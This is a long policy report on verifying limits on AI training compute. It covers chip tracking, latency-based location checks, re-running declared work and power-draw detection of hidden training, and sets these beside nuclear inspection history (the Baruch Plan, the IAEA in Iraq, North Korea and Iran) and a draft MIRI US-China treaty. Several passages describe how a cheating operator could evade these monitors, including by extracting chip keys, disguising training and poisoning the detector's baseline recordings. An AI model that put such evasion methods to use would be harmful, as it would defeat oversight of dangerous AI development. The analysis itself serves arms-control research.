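Counting the chips a factory makes does not establish who has them. Huawei allegedly obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC through front companies, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. A count at the factory would have included those chips but recorded the wrong owner. Chips also pass through distributors and many small resellers. Avellar and Grunewald expect checks on shipping documents to catch only cheats of low to moderate sophistication.

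### Asking a chip where it is

A chip can also help prove its location. A server at a known place sends it a challenge that it can answer only with its secret key, and measures how long the reply takes. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds must come from a chip no more than 1,000 kilometres away. A slow reply proves much less, because the owner can always add delay. If the inspector assumes ordinary internet routes, a faster private line can make a distant chip seem closer than it is.

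A cheat who extracts a chip's key can have another device respond in the chip's place. Scher and Thiergart think existing chips are probably not secure against a capable state that possesses them. The method also misses chips in transit or storage, which cannot respond until someone installs and connects them.

Chip tracking is still the closest of the chip-based methods to practical use. Avellar and Grunewald report a rudimentary prototype on Nvidia's H100 chip and put the cost at under $1 million for the software, plus $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers. Google already tracks its own AI chips, two sources told Reuters. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking rules in a proposed American law, the Chip Security Act, "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the act, said that Nvidia had privately told him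 it could comply, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia never put this in writing and did not respond when asked to confirm it. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that by December 2026 congressional leaders had approved adding the act to the annual defence bill, which Congress had yet to pass.

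An American tracking law may make a joint system harder to agree on. China's cybersecurity regulator has questioned Nvidia about possible backdoors in its chips, according to The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*. Nvidia denies there are any, but Beijing has little reason to trust a reporting system that an American company designed under American law.

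### Checking declared work

Once inspectors know how many chips a site holds, they can ask its operator to account for how the chips were used. The 100,000 chips in the example provide 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. A forbidden run needs about 7 million, so inspectors could rule out a run within that month by accounting for a little over 90% of the chip-hours. If the operator spread the run over a year, inspectors would need to account for more than 99% of the year's chip-hours.

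One way to check compliance is to repeat some of the operator's work. The operator records each job and gives inspectors a *hash* of the record, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the record. Inspectors then re-run randomly chosen jobs and compare the results. Until recently, rounding made this difficult, because the same calculation can give slightly different answers depending on the order in which a chip adds numbers. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) shows that inspectors can reproduce a model's output exactly on Nvidia hardware without slowing the original work. The operator has to record details such as the type of chip and how many requests it handled together, and the software has to avoid one class of operations. Inspectors would then need to re-run only a small sample to catch an operator who misreported part of its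 work.

That result covers inference (running a finished model). *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) extends re-running to fine-tuning (training an existing model further) by allowing for small rounding differences. Its method is meant for customers checking a commercial supplier, and they are likely to face less determined cheating than a treaty inspectorate would.

Re-running also requires the model and its code, which Scher and Thiergart say could be as sensitive as the location of a government's nuclear weapons. All three reports therefore rely on some kind of shared data centre, inspected by both sides and controlled by neither, that would re-run the work and release only a verdict. Building one that rival intelligence services would both trust is probably the largest practical obstacle to this method.

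Some chips offer an alternative called *confidential computing*. They run code in a sealed area that even the chip's owner cannot read, and sign a statement of what ran there. Anyone relying on that statement has to trust the chip's manufacturer, as *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) points out. Cryptographic proofs avoid this problem but still require a lot of computing. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), confidential computing on AI chips still needs research before regulators or treaty bodies could depend on it.

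### Looking for undeclared work

Re-running declared jobs can confirm that they took place, but a chip may have done other work between them. Sensors outside the chip could help detect some of this work. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording hashes of all traffic between a group of chips and the outside world, so that an operator could not invent a different history afterwards.

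The electric current a chip draws can also help reveal training, because the repeated step that updates the model leaves a recognisable pattern. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) measured the current that an Nvidia H200 drew and distinguished training from inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. Detection fell to between 48% and 88% against one of the more effective disguises, a form of diluted fine-tuning, but a second test for the update step raised it to at least 98%.

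In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded the current supplied to GPUs during permitted work and had a program flag anything different, instead of teaching it what cheating looks like. The program flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second intervals that contained training, even when Kimpson disguised the training in five ways. It also caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

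These results are impressive, but they come from one chip running a small model, and Kimpson did not test an operator who adapts to the detector. If 10,000 chips produced false alarms at the same rate, inspectors would receive about 27,000 a day. That rate is based on only one false alarm, however, and inspectors could ignore isolated alarms because a forbidden run would affect many chips for days or weeks. More worryingly, Kimpson also found that an operator who slipped 90 seconds of training into about half an hour of the recordings used to set the alarm threshold could make the program miss one type of hidden training completely. The program would raise no alarm on permitted work and would still detect undisguised training in a test. Inspectors would therefore have to know exactly what the chip was doing while they made those recordings.

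Power readings may also reveal more than a government expects. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) cites earlier work in which researchers inferred a neural network's structure from the magnetic field around a chip's power cable.

A cruder solution is to make large training runs impractical. Inspectors could divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones outside. The slow connections could carry text answers to customers but not the updates that groups exchange when they train a model together. Scher and Thiergart think this might be one of the best options if governments needed verification soon, because it uses existing equipment and reveals no code. But the slow connections might also block permitted work with images and video.

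### Building the check into the hardware

The security processors that Aarne and Petrie want to attach to AI chips could report a chip's location, compare its memory with the declared work, and control which other chips it communicates with. A sealed case would hold both the processor and the AI chip, and destroy the chip if someone tampered with it. Scher and Thiergart estimated that a version for location checks would take one to two years to develop and another year to manufacture and fit to existing chips. They thought building equally secure functions into the AI chips themselves would take perhaps three to five years.

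Harack and colleagues also prefer separate devices, partly because such devices would be easier to trust. Nobody can examine the whole structure of an advanced chip without destroying it, so a buyer cannot rule out a hidden function. A monitoring device can use older, simpler electronics, which rival states could manufacture together. Harack and colleagues think the first such devices might take only months of focused work, but acknowledge that nobody yet knows how difficult or expensive installing them at scale would be.

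### Asking people and using spies

Secret projects also need staff, who may talk. Suppose each person who knows about a violation has a 1% chance of reporting it each year. If 200 people know, the chance that at least one reports it within a year is 87%, but if only 20 know, it is 18%. A government can therefore reduce the risk of exposure by telling most of its engineers that the work is legal.

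Inspectors could also interview staff, and inconsistent answers might reveal a violation that nobody meant to report. Baker and colleagues note that governments already have experience with both methods and could introduce them with little preparation. Harack and colleagues doubt that an agreement could depend on these methods alone, because interviews can expose secrets unrelated to AI and witnesses may be unreliable.

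National intelligence agencies can look for sites a government has not declared by combining satellite images with intercepted messages, computer intrusions and informants. Scher and Thiergart think agencies may find data centres with more than 50,000 chips this way, but expect smaller ones to be much easier to hide. Even a large building may turn out to be an ordinary data centre. A government that learns of a hidden site from a spy may also be unable to show the other members of a joint body its evidence without exposing its source.

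### Why several checks are better than one

If three checks each catch 40% of violations in a year and fail independently, a violation escapes all three with probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 0.22, so together they catch about 78%. In the earlier example, with a 30% chance of breakout per year, deterrence required a detection rate, q, of 0.57. Three such checks together exceed that rate, but one alone does not reach it.

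This result depends on the checks being independent. If there is a 30% chance that the cheat has a trick that defeats all three, the combined detection rate falls to 0.7 × 0.78, or about 55%, which is no longer enough. If the checks always fail together, the rate is only 40%, the same as for a single check.

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, which they describe as largely independent: features inside chips, network monitors, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. But an undeclared data centre full of unregistered chips would escape both the network monitors and the power meters, because inspectors install them only where they know there are chips. It would also escape the features inside chips if its builders had disabled them or used chips without them. Interviews and whistleblowers would both fail if nobody outside a loyal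 inner group knew about the project. An inspectorate would do better to choose methods that fail for different reasons than to add more methods.

More checks also produce more false alarms. If each of the three independently raised a false alarm about a compliant state in 5% of years, at least one would do so in about 14% of years. Inspectors could investigate further after any alarm and accuse the state only if a second check supported the first, but they would then miss some real violations.

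### What makes detection harder over time

Better algorithms reduce the number of chips that a cheating member has to hide. If the computation needed for a given ability halved every year, a run that took 10,000 chips this year would take 1,250 in three years. The members could lower the FLOP threshold to match, but inspectors would then have to cover more sites, including smaller ones, with the same staff, and a register that was accurate enough at first might no longer be accurate enough.

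Developers are also learning to train one model across several sites. With newer methods, groups of chips work mostly on their own and exchange updates only occasionally, which can reduce the traffic between them by orders of magnitude. Slow connections are therefore a weaker barrier to training, and a cheat has less need for one enormous building that a satellite could find. Harack and colleagues plan for distributed training that loses little efficiency, so they expect inspectors to need to monitor small data centres as well as large ones. MIRI's *Summary*, which updates Scher and Thiergart's work for 2026, still lists distributed training and more efficient algorithms among the main difficulties.

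A cap on training also misses abilities that come from inference, the computing a finished model does to answer questions. A developer can often get better answers by letting the model compute for longer on each question, and a power monitor like Kimpson's would treat that as permitted work. Members could limit inference too, but that would also restrict service to customers. MIRI suggests chips that can run models but cannot train them. Companies already sell chips specialised for inference, but MIRI warns that a determined state might still manage to train on them. Even a chip that could not train at all would not limit how long a model computes on each question.

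The register would become less reliable if a country could produce chips independently. Scher and Thiergart thought that tracking the most advanced lithography machines would probably prevent secret production for years. But Eastland reports that Nvidia has stopped selling even its H200 chips to China, and that Congress is close to restricting sales of ASML's chipmaking equipment there. Both give China more reason to build its own supply. If it succeeded, inspectors could no longer work out how many chips might be missing unless China let them count at its factories too.

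## Nuclear control: the Baruch Plan and the International Atomic Energy Agency

In 1946, when only the United States had nuclear weapons, its officials considered two ways to stop other countries from building them. An international authority could run every dangerous plant itself, or states could run the plants and let inspectors in. The United States proposed an international authority in the Baruch Plan, but the talks failed. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, inspects plants that states run.

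### Owning the dangerous plants

The plan began with a group of advisers led by David Lilienthal, who ran a public electricity company. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer supplied many of the group's ideas. In March 1946 the advisers reported that inspection alone would not stop countries from building bombs. A government needs much the same mines, reactors and enrichment plants for electricity as for bombs, so inspectors would often have to guess at its intentions. The advisers also expected trouble recruiting inspectors, because good scientists would find it dull to police other people's work.

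The Baruch Plan proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would control the world's uranium and run every plant capable of making bomb material. States could still do safer work under licence, such as making radioactive isotopes for hospitals. This would make violations much easier to recognise, because only the Authority could enrich uranium and any national enrichment plant would be a violation, whatever its stated purpose.

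The Authority would also spread its plants across several countries. A government could seize the plants on its own territory, but everyone would notice, and its rivals would have plants on their territory too. In the earlier breakout condition, sole ownership raises the chance of detection (q), and spreading the plants lowers the chance that a cheat wins outright (b).

The scheme needed a stable line between dangerous and safe work. Lilienthal's group hoped that engineers could "denature" reactor fuel to make it hard to use in a bomb, but this proved far too optimistic. An AI agreement that treats all training below a FLOP threshold as safe relies on a similar assumption.

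President Harry Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946. Baruch kept the Authority but added penalties for violations such as possessing a bomb or seizing one of the Authority's plants, and he insisted that no country could veto them. He said little about who would pay. The steps would have come in this order:

1. States sign a treaty that creates the Authority and sets out the later stages.
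2. The Authority surveys the world's uranium and takes control of it.
3. The Authority takes over the dangerous plants, and the United States shares its technical knowledge in stages.
4. Once the controls and penalties are working, the United States stops making bombs and disposes of those it has.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed roughly the reverse. States would first ban nuclear weapons and destroy all existing ones within three months of the ban taking effect. Each government would then pass laws to punish violations on its own territory. International controls would come later, and the permanent members of the Security Council would keep their vetoes. In 1947 the Soviet Union accepted periodic inspections of declared plants but still refused international ownership.

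Each plan's order of steps left one side exposed during the transition. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have to reveal its uranium deposits and give up its bomb project while the United States still had bombs. Under Gromyko's, the United States would destroy its bombs without being able to check whether Soviet scientists were building one. They were, and their first reactor started up on 25 December 1946. On 30 December the Commission endorsed the American approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The proposal then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, and the talks had produced no agreement by August 1949, when the Soviet Union exploded its first bomb.

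Baruch thought that penalties would be worthless if a violator could veto them. Dean Acheson, the State Department official who had overseen Lilienthal's group, objected that punishing a great power would mean war regardless of the voting rules. Acheson had the better argument, because deterrence depends on the chance that governments would act on a violation (r in the earlier model), and removing the veto allows them to act without making them more willing to.

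But dropping the clause would probably not have saved the plan. Soviet officials also expected America's friends to outvote them in the Authority, and they did not want foreigners surveying and running part of their economy. Stalin may have wanted a bomb on any terms. Truman told Baruch that the United States should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure nobody else could arm.

### Inspecting what states own

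Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, a state without nuclear weapons must sign a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA. The state declares all its nuclear material. Inspectors weigh and sample the material, seal containers, install cameras and compare their findings with the operator's accounts. They aim to detect in time the loss of a "significant quantity", which is roughly enough for one bomb. For highly enriched uranium, this is 25 kilograms of the isotope uranium-235.

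The five nuclear-weapon states in the Non-Proliferation Treaty choose which civilian plants to open to inspectors. India, Pakistan and Israel, which never joined, accept safeguards only at particular sites. The IAEA therefore has the fewest inspection rights in the countries with the most dangerous technology. A limit on advanced AI would need its strictest inspections in the countries with the most advanced AI, so proposals for an "IAEA for AI" cannot simply copy the agency's agreements.

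*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes the agency's decision-making body, a 35-member Board of Governors. Thirteen seats go to countries with advanced nuclear technology, and all member countries elect the other 22 for two-year terms, with seats for each region. The Board chooses the director general by a two-thirds majority, subject to the full membership's approval. Rafael Grossi, an Argentine diplomat, has held the post since 2019.

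No country has a veto on the Board, which can find a state in non-compliance by a simple majority. Under the agency's Statute it then "shall" report the state to the UN Security Council, though in practice it can wait (ABP Live, *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council*, 2026). The agency can withdraw its own technical help and suspend a state's membership rights. Only the Security Council can authorise force or order sanctions that bind every country, and either step needs nine of its fifteen votes and no veto from the United States, Russia, China, Britain or France. Baruch wanted to abolish this veto, which still protects those five countries and their allies.

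### Who pays for the inspectors

Member states fund the agency's regular budget through assessed contributions. IAEA's *Scale of Assessment of Member States’ Contributions towards the Regular Budget* (2025) explains that the agency's staff start from the United Nations' budget scale. The United States, the largest payer, has a base rate of 25%, compared with 22% at the UN. The staff multiply most other countries' UN rates by about 0.962 so that the shares add up to 100%.

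A country that pays 2% of the UN budget therefore has a base rate of about 1.92%. For 2026 it owes about €5.1 million towards the agency's general work and €3.3 million towards safeguards (€2.9 million if it still gets the safeguards discount). Thirty-two mostly richer members cover the shortfall from these discounts. Every member is supposed to pay within 30 days of the request or by the start of the year, whichever is later.

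The IAEA's *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025) puts the regular budget for 2026 at €442.1 million, the same as in 2025. Verification gets €171.4 million, or 39% of the operating budget. The regular budget does not cover another €51.3 million of verification work, so the agency has to look for donors. Such unfunded work totals €187.6 million across the whole budget.

Donors have their own interests. Radio Farda's *آمریکا یک میلیون دلار برای کمک به آژانس* reported that in November 2023 the US mission in Vienna put the extra cost of verification in Iran at €2.2 million and offered €1 million of it, on top of its normal dues. The money may have been useful, but it also let Iran's main adversary pay directly for inspections of Iran. China complained the same year that Western countries risked privatising the agency, according to Bloomberg's *UN Nuclear Watchdog Risks Running Out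 of Money on US, China Standoff*.

The budget freeze is also a cut in real terms, because members dropped a planned price adjustment of 3.8% a year. This costs the agency €51 million over 2026 and 2027. Members disagree about how to spend the remaining money. In February the G-77 (2026), a group of developing countries, asked for a budget that treated safeguards, safety and the peaceful use of nuclear technology as equally important. For many of these countries, help with reactors or cancer treatment is the main benefit of membership. In May the G-77 noted that keeping the freeze for 2027 meant another 3.8% reduction.

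Late payment does more immediate damage. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 2* reports that members still owed €124.2 million to the regular budget after 2025. It describes this as nearly a third of the year's dues, though the figure is closer to 28%. That sum would cover about three and a half months of the agency's usual spending. Staff costs take up 74% of the operating budget, so the agency has little besides staff to cut when cash runs short.

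In June 2026 IAEA Director General Rafael Grossi warned that the agency could cover operations only until mid-August. The European Union's *EU Statement Any other business Financial situation of the IAEA* (2026) reported that more than half the members had not yet paid, including some of the largest contributors. The agency had already found savings, including some from staff benefits. The Korea Times' *Funding crisis leaves UN nuclear watchdog begging for resources* (2026) reported that the crisis continued in September and attributed it to late payment by the wealthiest members. The United States and China together owe 45% of the dues, and both have increasingly paid late.

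A similar crisis in September 2023 had shown how much the agency depended on the United States and China. The United States owed €77 million and China €60 million, and Grossi said that the agency might be "grinding to a halt in a month". The United States tends to pay at the end of the year, so some of the delay is habit. But Bloomberg noted that governments traditionally use money to influence UN agencies.

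The penalty for not paying dues is mild, since a member loses its vote only once it owes two years' worth. The United States' dues are about €110 million a year, so it could fall nearly €220 million behind, half the agency's annual budget, and still vote on what inspectors should do.

The OPCW, the chemical weapons inspectorate, was missing a quarter of its €83 million budget in November 2026, according to *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026). A weapons specialist told Reuters that the United States had paid only 20% of its €17 million contribution by October. According to The Times of Israel's *Missing US payments leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (2026), the organisation had used up its €8 million reserve and planned to pause operations in December, including deployments to Syria, where inspectors have found large undeclared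 stocks.

A joint AI body would face the same danger if the United States and China paid most of its costs. The sums are small for either government, so members could cheaply remove this weakness, for example by paying a year or two in advance into a fund they could not withdraw from.

### Iraq before 1991: inspectors looked in the wrong places

Iraq joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and IAEA inspectors regularly checked the fuel at its declared research reactors and found none missing. But after Israel bombed the Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq secretly began trying to enrich uranium. Some of this work took place at Tuwaitha, the site inspectors were visiting, in buildings they had no routine right to enter.

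Inspectors uncovered Iraq's nuclear weapons programme only after the 1991 Gulf War, when the Security Council gave them much wider powers. Iraq had spent heavily on separating uranium isotopes with large electromagnets, a method from the 1940s that foreign experts had assumed nobody would still use.

This was a failure of detection. The inspectors correctly assessed whether Iraq's declared material matched its declaration, but nobody was checking whether the declaration was complete. The Board found Iraq in non-compliance in July 1991, soon after the evidence came out, when the Security Council was already enforcing the ceasefire terms.

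After the agency missed the Iraqi programme, members responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997. A state that accepts it must tell the agency about much more of its nuclear industry, and inspectors can visit more places at short notice and collect dust that may contain traces of secret work. But a state can decline to sign it. Missing the Iraqi programme also lost the agency support. Bloomberg links its financial trouble in the mid-1990s to some members' loss of confidence in safeguards.

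An AI inspectorate that visited only declared data centres would repeat the mistake unless it also tracked chips from the factory.

### North Korea: caught, then gone

In North Korea, inspectors quickly found evidence that contradicted the country's account of its plutonium production. Its safeguards agreement took effect in April 1992, and it declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, only once. Inspectors wiped surfaces in the plant and analysed the particles. Plutonium's composition changes as it ages, and the samples indicated that North Korea had separated it several times. American satellite images also showed what looked like two hidden waste sites.

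In February 1993 the Board asked for a special inspection of those sites. North Korea refused, and in March it gave the three months' notice the treaty requires for withdrawal. The Board reported North Korea to the Security Council on 1 April. The Council, with China abstaining, only asked North Korea to reconsider its withdrawal.

North Korea suspended its withdrawal a day before it took effect, and in 1994 it agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium plants in return for fuel oil and two new reactors. The freeze held for eight years, then collapsed after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December 2002 and announced its final withdrawal in January 2003. The Board reported North Korea to the Council again in February, and again the Council took no action. The UN imposed broad sanctions only in October 2006,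 after North Korea's first nuclear test.

In North Korea's case, detection and decision worked, but enforcement failed. The Board referred the case less than two months after North Korea refused an inspection, but sanctions took more than 13 years to follow. Enforcement was difficult because China did not want its neighbour to collapse and a war would have exposed Seoul to North Korean artillery. The treaty's withdrawal clause made it harder still, since a state could use the treaty to gain technology and training, then leave on three months' notice.

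The sanctions have since become harder to monitor. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that had tracked violations for the Council.

An AI agreement could require a departing member to return or disable the chips it obtained under the agreement, but the other members would have to enforce this after it had left. Three months' notice would also be a long time in AI, since the training run in the earlier example took about a month.

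### Iran: from a working deal to no access

An exiled opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002, and the Board reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006. The Council demanded that Iran stop certain activities, and imposed a series of sanctions when it did not. In 2015 Iran accepted limits on enrichment and extensive inspections in return for relief from sanctions. By then all three parts of the system had worked, though it had taken 13 years.

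The United States left that deal in 2018, while the IAEA was still reporting that Iran complied. As American sanctions returned, Iran gradually abandoned the limits. The earlier compliance condition shows why good inspections could not prevent this. With the example payoffs, a state complies if inspectors have at least an 11% chance of catching a violation each year. If renewed sanctions cut the value of complying from 3 to 1.5 and nothing else changes, the required chance rises to 78%. If the value falls below about 1.4, the state will not comply even if detection is certain.

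Iran was also obstructing the agency. In 2023 it withdrew permission for several experienced inspectors, a third of the core team according to Grossi. Iranian officials said they had excluded only three or four biased Europeans and that about 120 inspectors could still enter. The agency was nonetheless able to measure Iran's declared stock of uranium enriched to 60%, which grew from about 128 kilograms in late 2023 to 440.9 kilograms by June 2025. Bombs usually use uranium enriched to about 90%. If Iran enriched this stock further, it would be enough for ten bombs, assuming each needs 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the amount in about 42 kilograms of 60% enriched uranium.

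The dispute that reached the Board concerned an older issue. Grossi's June 2025 *IAEA Director General's Introductory Statement to the Board of Governors* describes how inspectors had found man-made uranium particles at three places that Iran had never declared. Iran could not give the agency a credible explanation, and on 12 June the Board found it in non-compliance. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States soon joined in.

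Iran then suspended cooperation. By November 2025 inspectors were back at many undamaged sites but not at the bombed ones (IAEA, 2025). A second war began on 28 February 2026 and stopped all fieldwork. In June Grossi told the Board that the agency had lost "continuity of knowledge" of the material at the bombed sites (IAEA, 2026), meaning that the chain of seals, measurements and camera records had broken. Inspectors who return may have to use records that Iran controls to reconstruct where the uranium went. The agency thinks that more than 200 kilograms of the 60% stock is still at one site but cannot confirm it.

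The Board finally reported Iran to the Security Council on 9 September 2026, by 23 votes to three with eight abstentions, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. Russia, China and Niger voted against. It had put off this step three times since its finding 15 months earlier. (The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) dates the finding to June 2026, but the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026) confirms that it came a year before.)

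Russia and China can veto any new Security Council measure against Iran, and they said the referral had no legal basis. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group called it "an exercise in futility" in AFP's *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026).

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran included a way around the UN Security Council veto. If a participant complained that Iran was breaking the deal, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them suspended, so a veto could help restore the sanctions but not block them. Britain, France and Germany used this "snapback" in 2025. The voting rule worked, but Russia and China refused to recognise the result. A joint AI body could use the same rule to make penalties automatic, but its most powerful members might still ignore them.

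By November 2026 inspectors had visited the Bushehr power station but had no access to the bombed sites. The agency told members in a report that it could not conclude that Iran had kept its nuclear material out of military use, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. It has never inspected an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran told it about shortly before the first war, and does not know exactly where the plant is, according to JNS's *Iran says IAEA can’t resume inspections until US military threat removed*. But Grossi told the Security Council in October that the agency had seen no attempt to repair or rebuild the damaged facilities since June 2025.

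On 15 November Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, ruled out access to the damaged sites until the war had definitively ended and Iran's conditions had been met. He suspected that the inspections were meant to show how well American weapons had worked, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026). Iran has an obvious interest in hiding the uranium, but this fear has some basis, because a report on which tunnels had survived would help anyone planning another strike. Coe and Vaynman describe this trade-off between reassurance and exposure.

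On 12 November Iran's Assembly of Experts, a senior clerical body, urged the leadership to consider leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to The Insider's *Иран отказался обсуждать с МАГАТЭ возвращение инспекторов, пока США угрожают новыми ударами*.

Inspectors kept track of Iran's declared uranium until the bombing, and they also found traces of undeclared work. The Board was slow to reach its decision, since the agency had been investigating those traces since 2018. Enforcement was the larger failure. The United States withdrew sanctions relief while Iran was complying, and it and Israel later used force outside the agency's process. The strikes badly damaged Iran's three main enrichment plants, so they may well have delayed a bomb. But they also ended the inspections that had let other governments know where the uranium was, and those governments may conclude that declaring a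 site makes it a target.

This would be a serious problem for any AI agreement that relied on members to bomb or sabotage a violator's data centres. Members could use the declared locations of chips as a target list, so a state that expected an attack would have reason to hide some chips even if it had no plan to use them.

### Who inspects whom

The IAEA is one of several ways to organise inspection. The Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University in Sweden keeps a database of arms control agreements that covers 99 verification mechanisms from 1959 to 2015. Two teams analysed it at an event on AI governance in April 2026. The counts below are based on figures in *Who Watches?* by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues.

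| Who inspects | Bilateral agreements | Multilateral agreements |
|---|---|---|
| The parties inspect each other | 58 (95%) | 20 (53%) |
| An institution inspects | 3 (5%) | 18 (47%) |
| Total mechanisms | 61 | 38 |

Even in multilateral agreements, states inspect each other slightly more often than an institution inspects them. Of the 18 institutional mechanisms in these agreements, ten use a body that the treaty created and eight use an existing outside body.

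In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari report the same percentages as Chennery and colleagues, but they count 33 treaties where Chennery and colleagues count 31 agreements. Neither team explains the difference, and there is no good reason to prefer either number. The difference does not affect the table, which counts mechanisms.

Mutual inspection can be very intrusive. Under a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory for thirteen years and checked what left it, while Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. Mutual inspection becomes unmanageable with many members. Two states need only two inspection teams, but if 50 states all inspected one another, there would be 2,450 pairings of inspector and host. Andersson Sundén and colleagues add that a neutral body's findings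 are harder to dismiss as political, although Iran, Russia and China have all dismissed the IAEA's work that way.

Institutions also carry out nine of the 13 *challenge inspections* in the database, which check suspected violations, although institutions account for only 21 of the 99 mechanisms. But Andersson Sundén and colleagues say that states tend not to use their right to demand an inspection when the suspect has a great power as its patron. They propose letting unusual computing activity trigger an inspection automatically, so that no government has to make the accusation. This would help with delays like the Board's, but a state could still refuse to admit inspectors, as North Korea did.

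The two teams draw different lessons. Chennery and colleagues would start with bilateral arrangements in which governments oversee AI laboratories, and prepare an international inspectorate for later. Andersson Sundén and colleagues think bilateral exchanges will not be enough and want a new organisation modelled partly on the OPCW. They also warn that the organisation would struggle to hire, just as Lilienthal's advisers worried about hiring physicists in 1946. Inspectors at the IAEA and OPCW earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

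The database records what agreements provide for, not how well they worked, so it cannot show which team is right. It counts an inspectorate that misses a bomb programme the same as one that finds it. It also leaves out every agreement that states failed to reach, including the Baruch Plan, so it cannot show whether a different inspection model would have made one possible. With about three mechanisms per agreement, a few detailed treaties can dominate the percentages. Several of the bilateral treaties were between Washington and Moscow, so the 95% may reflect how two nuclear rivals behaved as much as the number of parties. That might make the figure more relevant to the United States and China, but weak evidence about how any other pair of countries should inspect each other.

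## A US-China coalition to halt superintelligence: the MIRI draft agreement

In most bilateral arms control agreements, the two governments inspect each other instead of relying on an institution. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has drafted an AI agreement under which the United States and China would also inspect each other, with support from a joint technical body.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft agreement of fifteen articles, with a commentary on each. A coalition led by the US and China would halt progress towards superintelligence until researchers knew how to build it safely, which could take decades. People could keep using existing AI. The four authors work on MIRI's technical governance team and share its expectation of catastrophe, but they argue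 that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify a halt. They admit that the agreement would give up the American lead, forgo some benefits of better AI and risk exposing secrets to inspectors. They also accept that the political will for it does not yet exist.

MIRI therefore suggests proceeding in steps. The United States and China would first promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure such as power grids, and each would start tracking chips at home. They would then open secure channels between officials, tell each other about their most powerful systems and give notice of large training runs. They would negotiate limits and test inspections together only after that. The incident hotline that the two governments agreed to in September 2026 resembles part of the second step, but nothing they have published commits either to disclosing its systems or training runs.

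### Two governments decide and pay

An Executive Council would govern the coalition. Its first members would be the United States and China, which could later admit others. The Council would set policy, adopt the budget and approve surprise inspections. It could act only by consensus, so each member would have a veto.

The Council also appoints and can dismiss the Director-General of a Coalition Technical Body, who serves a four-year term, renewable once. The Body starts with seven divisions. Five track chips and their manufacture, verify how owners use chips, classify research, collect information and test models. The other two handle administration and legal questions.

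The Director-General can propose changes to the technical limits and, in an emergency, can change some of them immediately, including the training thresholds. Emergency changes lapse after 30 days unless the Council approves them. Either the United States or China could therefore block a lasting change.

Amendments to the agreement also need only the Council's consensus. Other members may suggest amendments, join discussions when the Council invites them and attend a review conference every three years, but they have no vote. Two foreign governments could therefore rewrite a member's obligations without its agreement. Scher and colleagues compare the Council to the IAEA's Board of Governors, but no country has a veto on that board.

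The website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* carries what appears to be an earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, with more conventional governing bodies. A conference of all members, with one vote each, would decide the policy and budget. The council would have five seats for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten for elected countries. It could approve an inspection by simple majority. Every member would pay on a scale derived from the UN's.

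In the later text, only Council members pay, on a scale they set themselves. This spares poorer countries the expense but makes the budget depend on the United States and China, whose late payments already strain the IAEA. Under this agreement, the two would owe the whole budget, either could refuse to adopt it, and neither would face a set penalty for paying late.

### What members could still train

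The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Because nobody can safely test for that, the agreement limits computing instead. It treats unauthorised AI development above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, so inspectors would not have to prove what a developer intended.

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training with up to 10^22 operations | Allowed without notice |
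| Training with 10^22 to 10^24 operations | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve it |
| Training with more than 10^24 operations | Banned |
| Further training of a model that predates the agreement, with more than 10^23 operations | Banned |
| Keeping chips with more computing power than 16 H100s together | Allowed only at a declared, monitored site |

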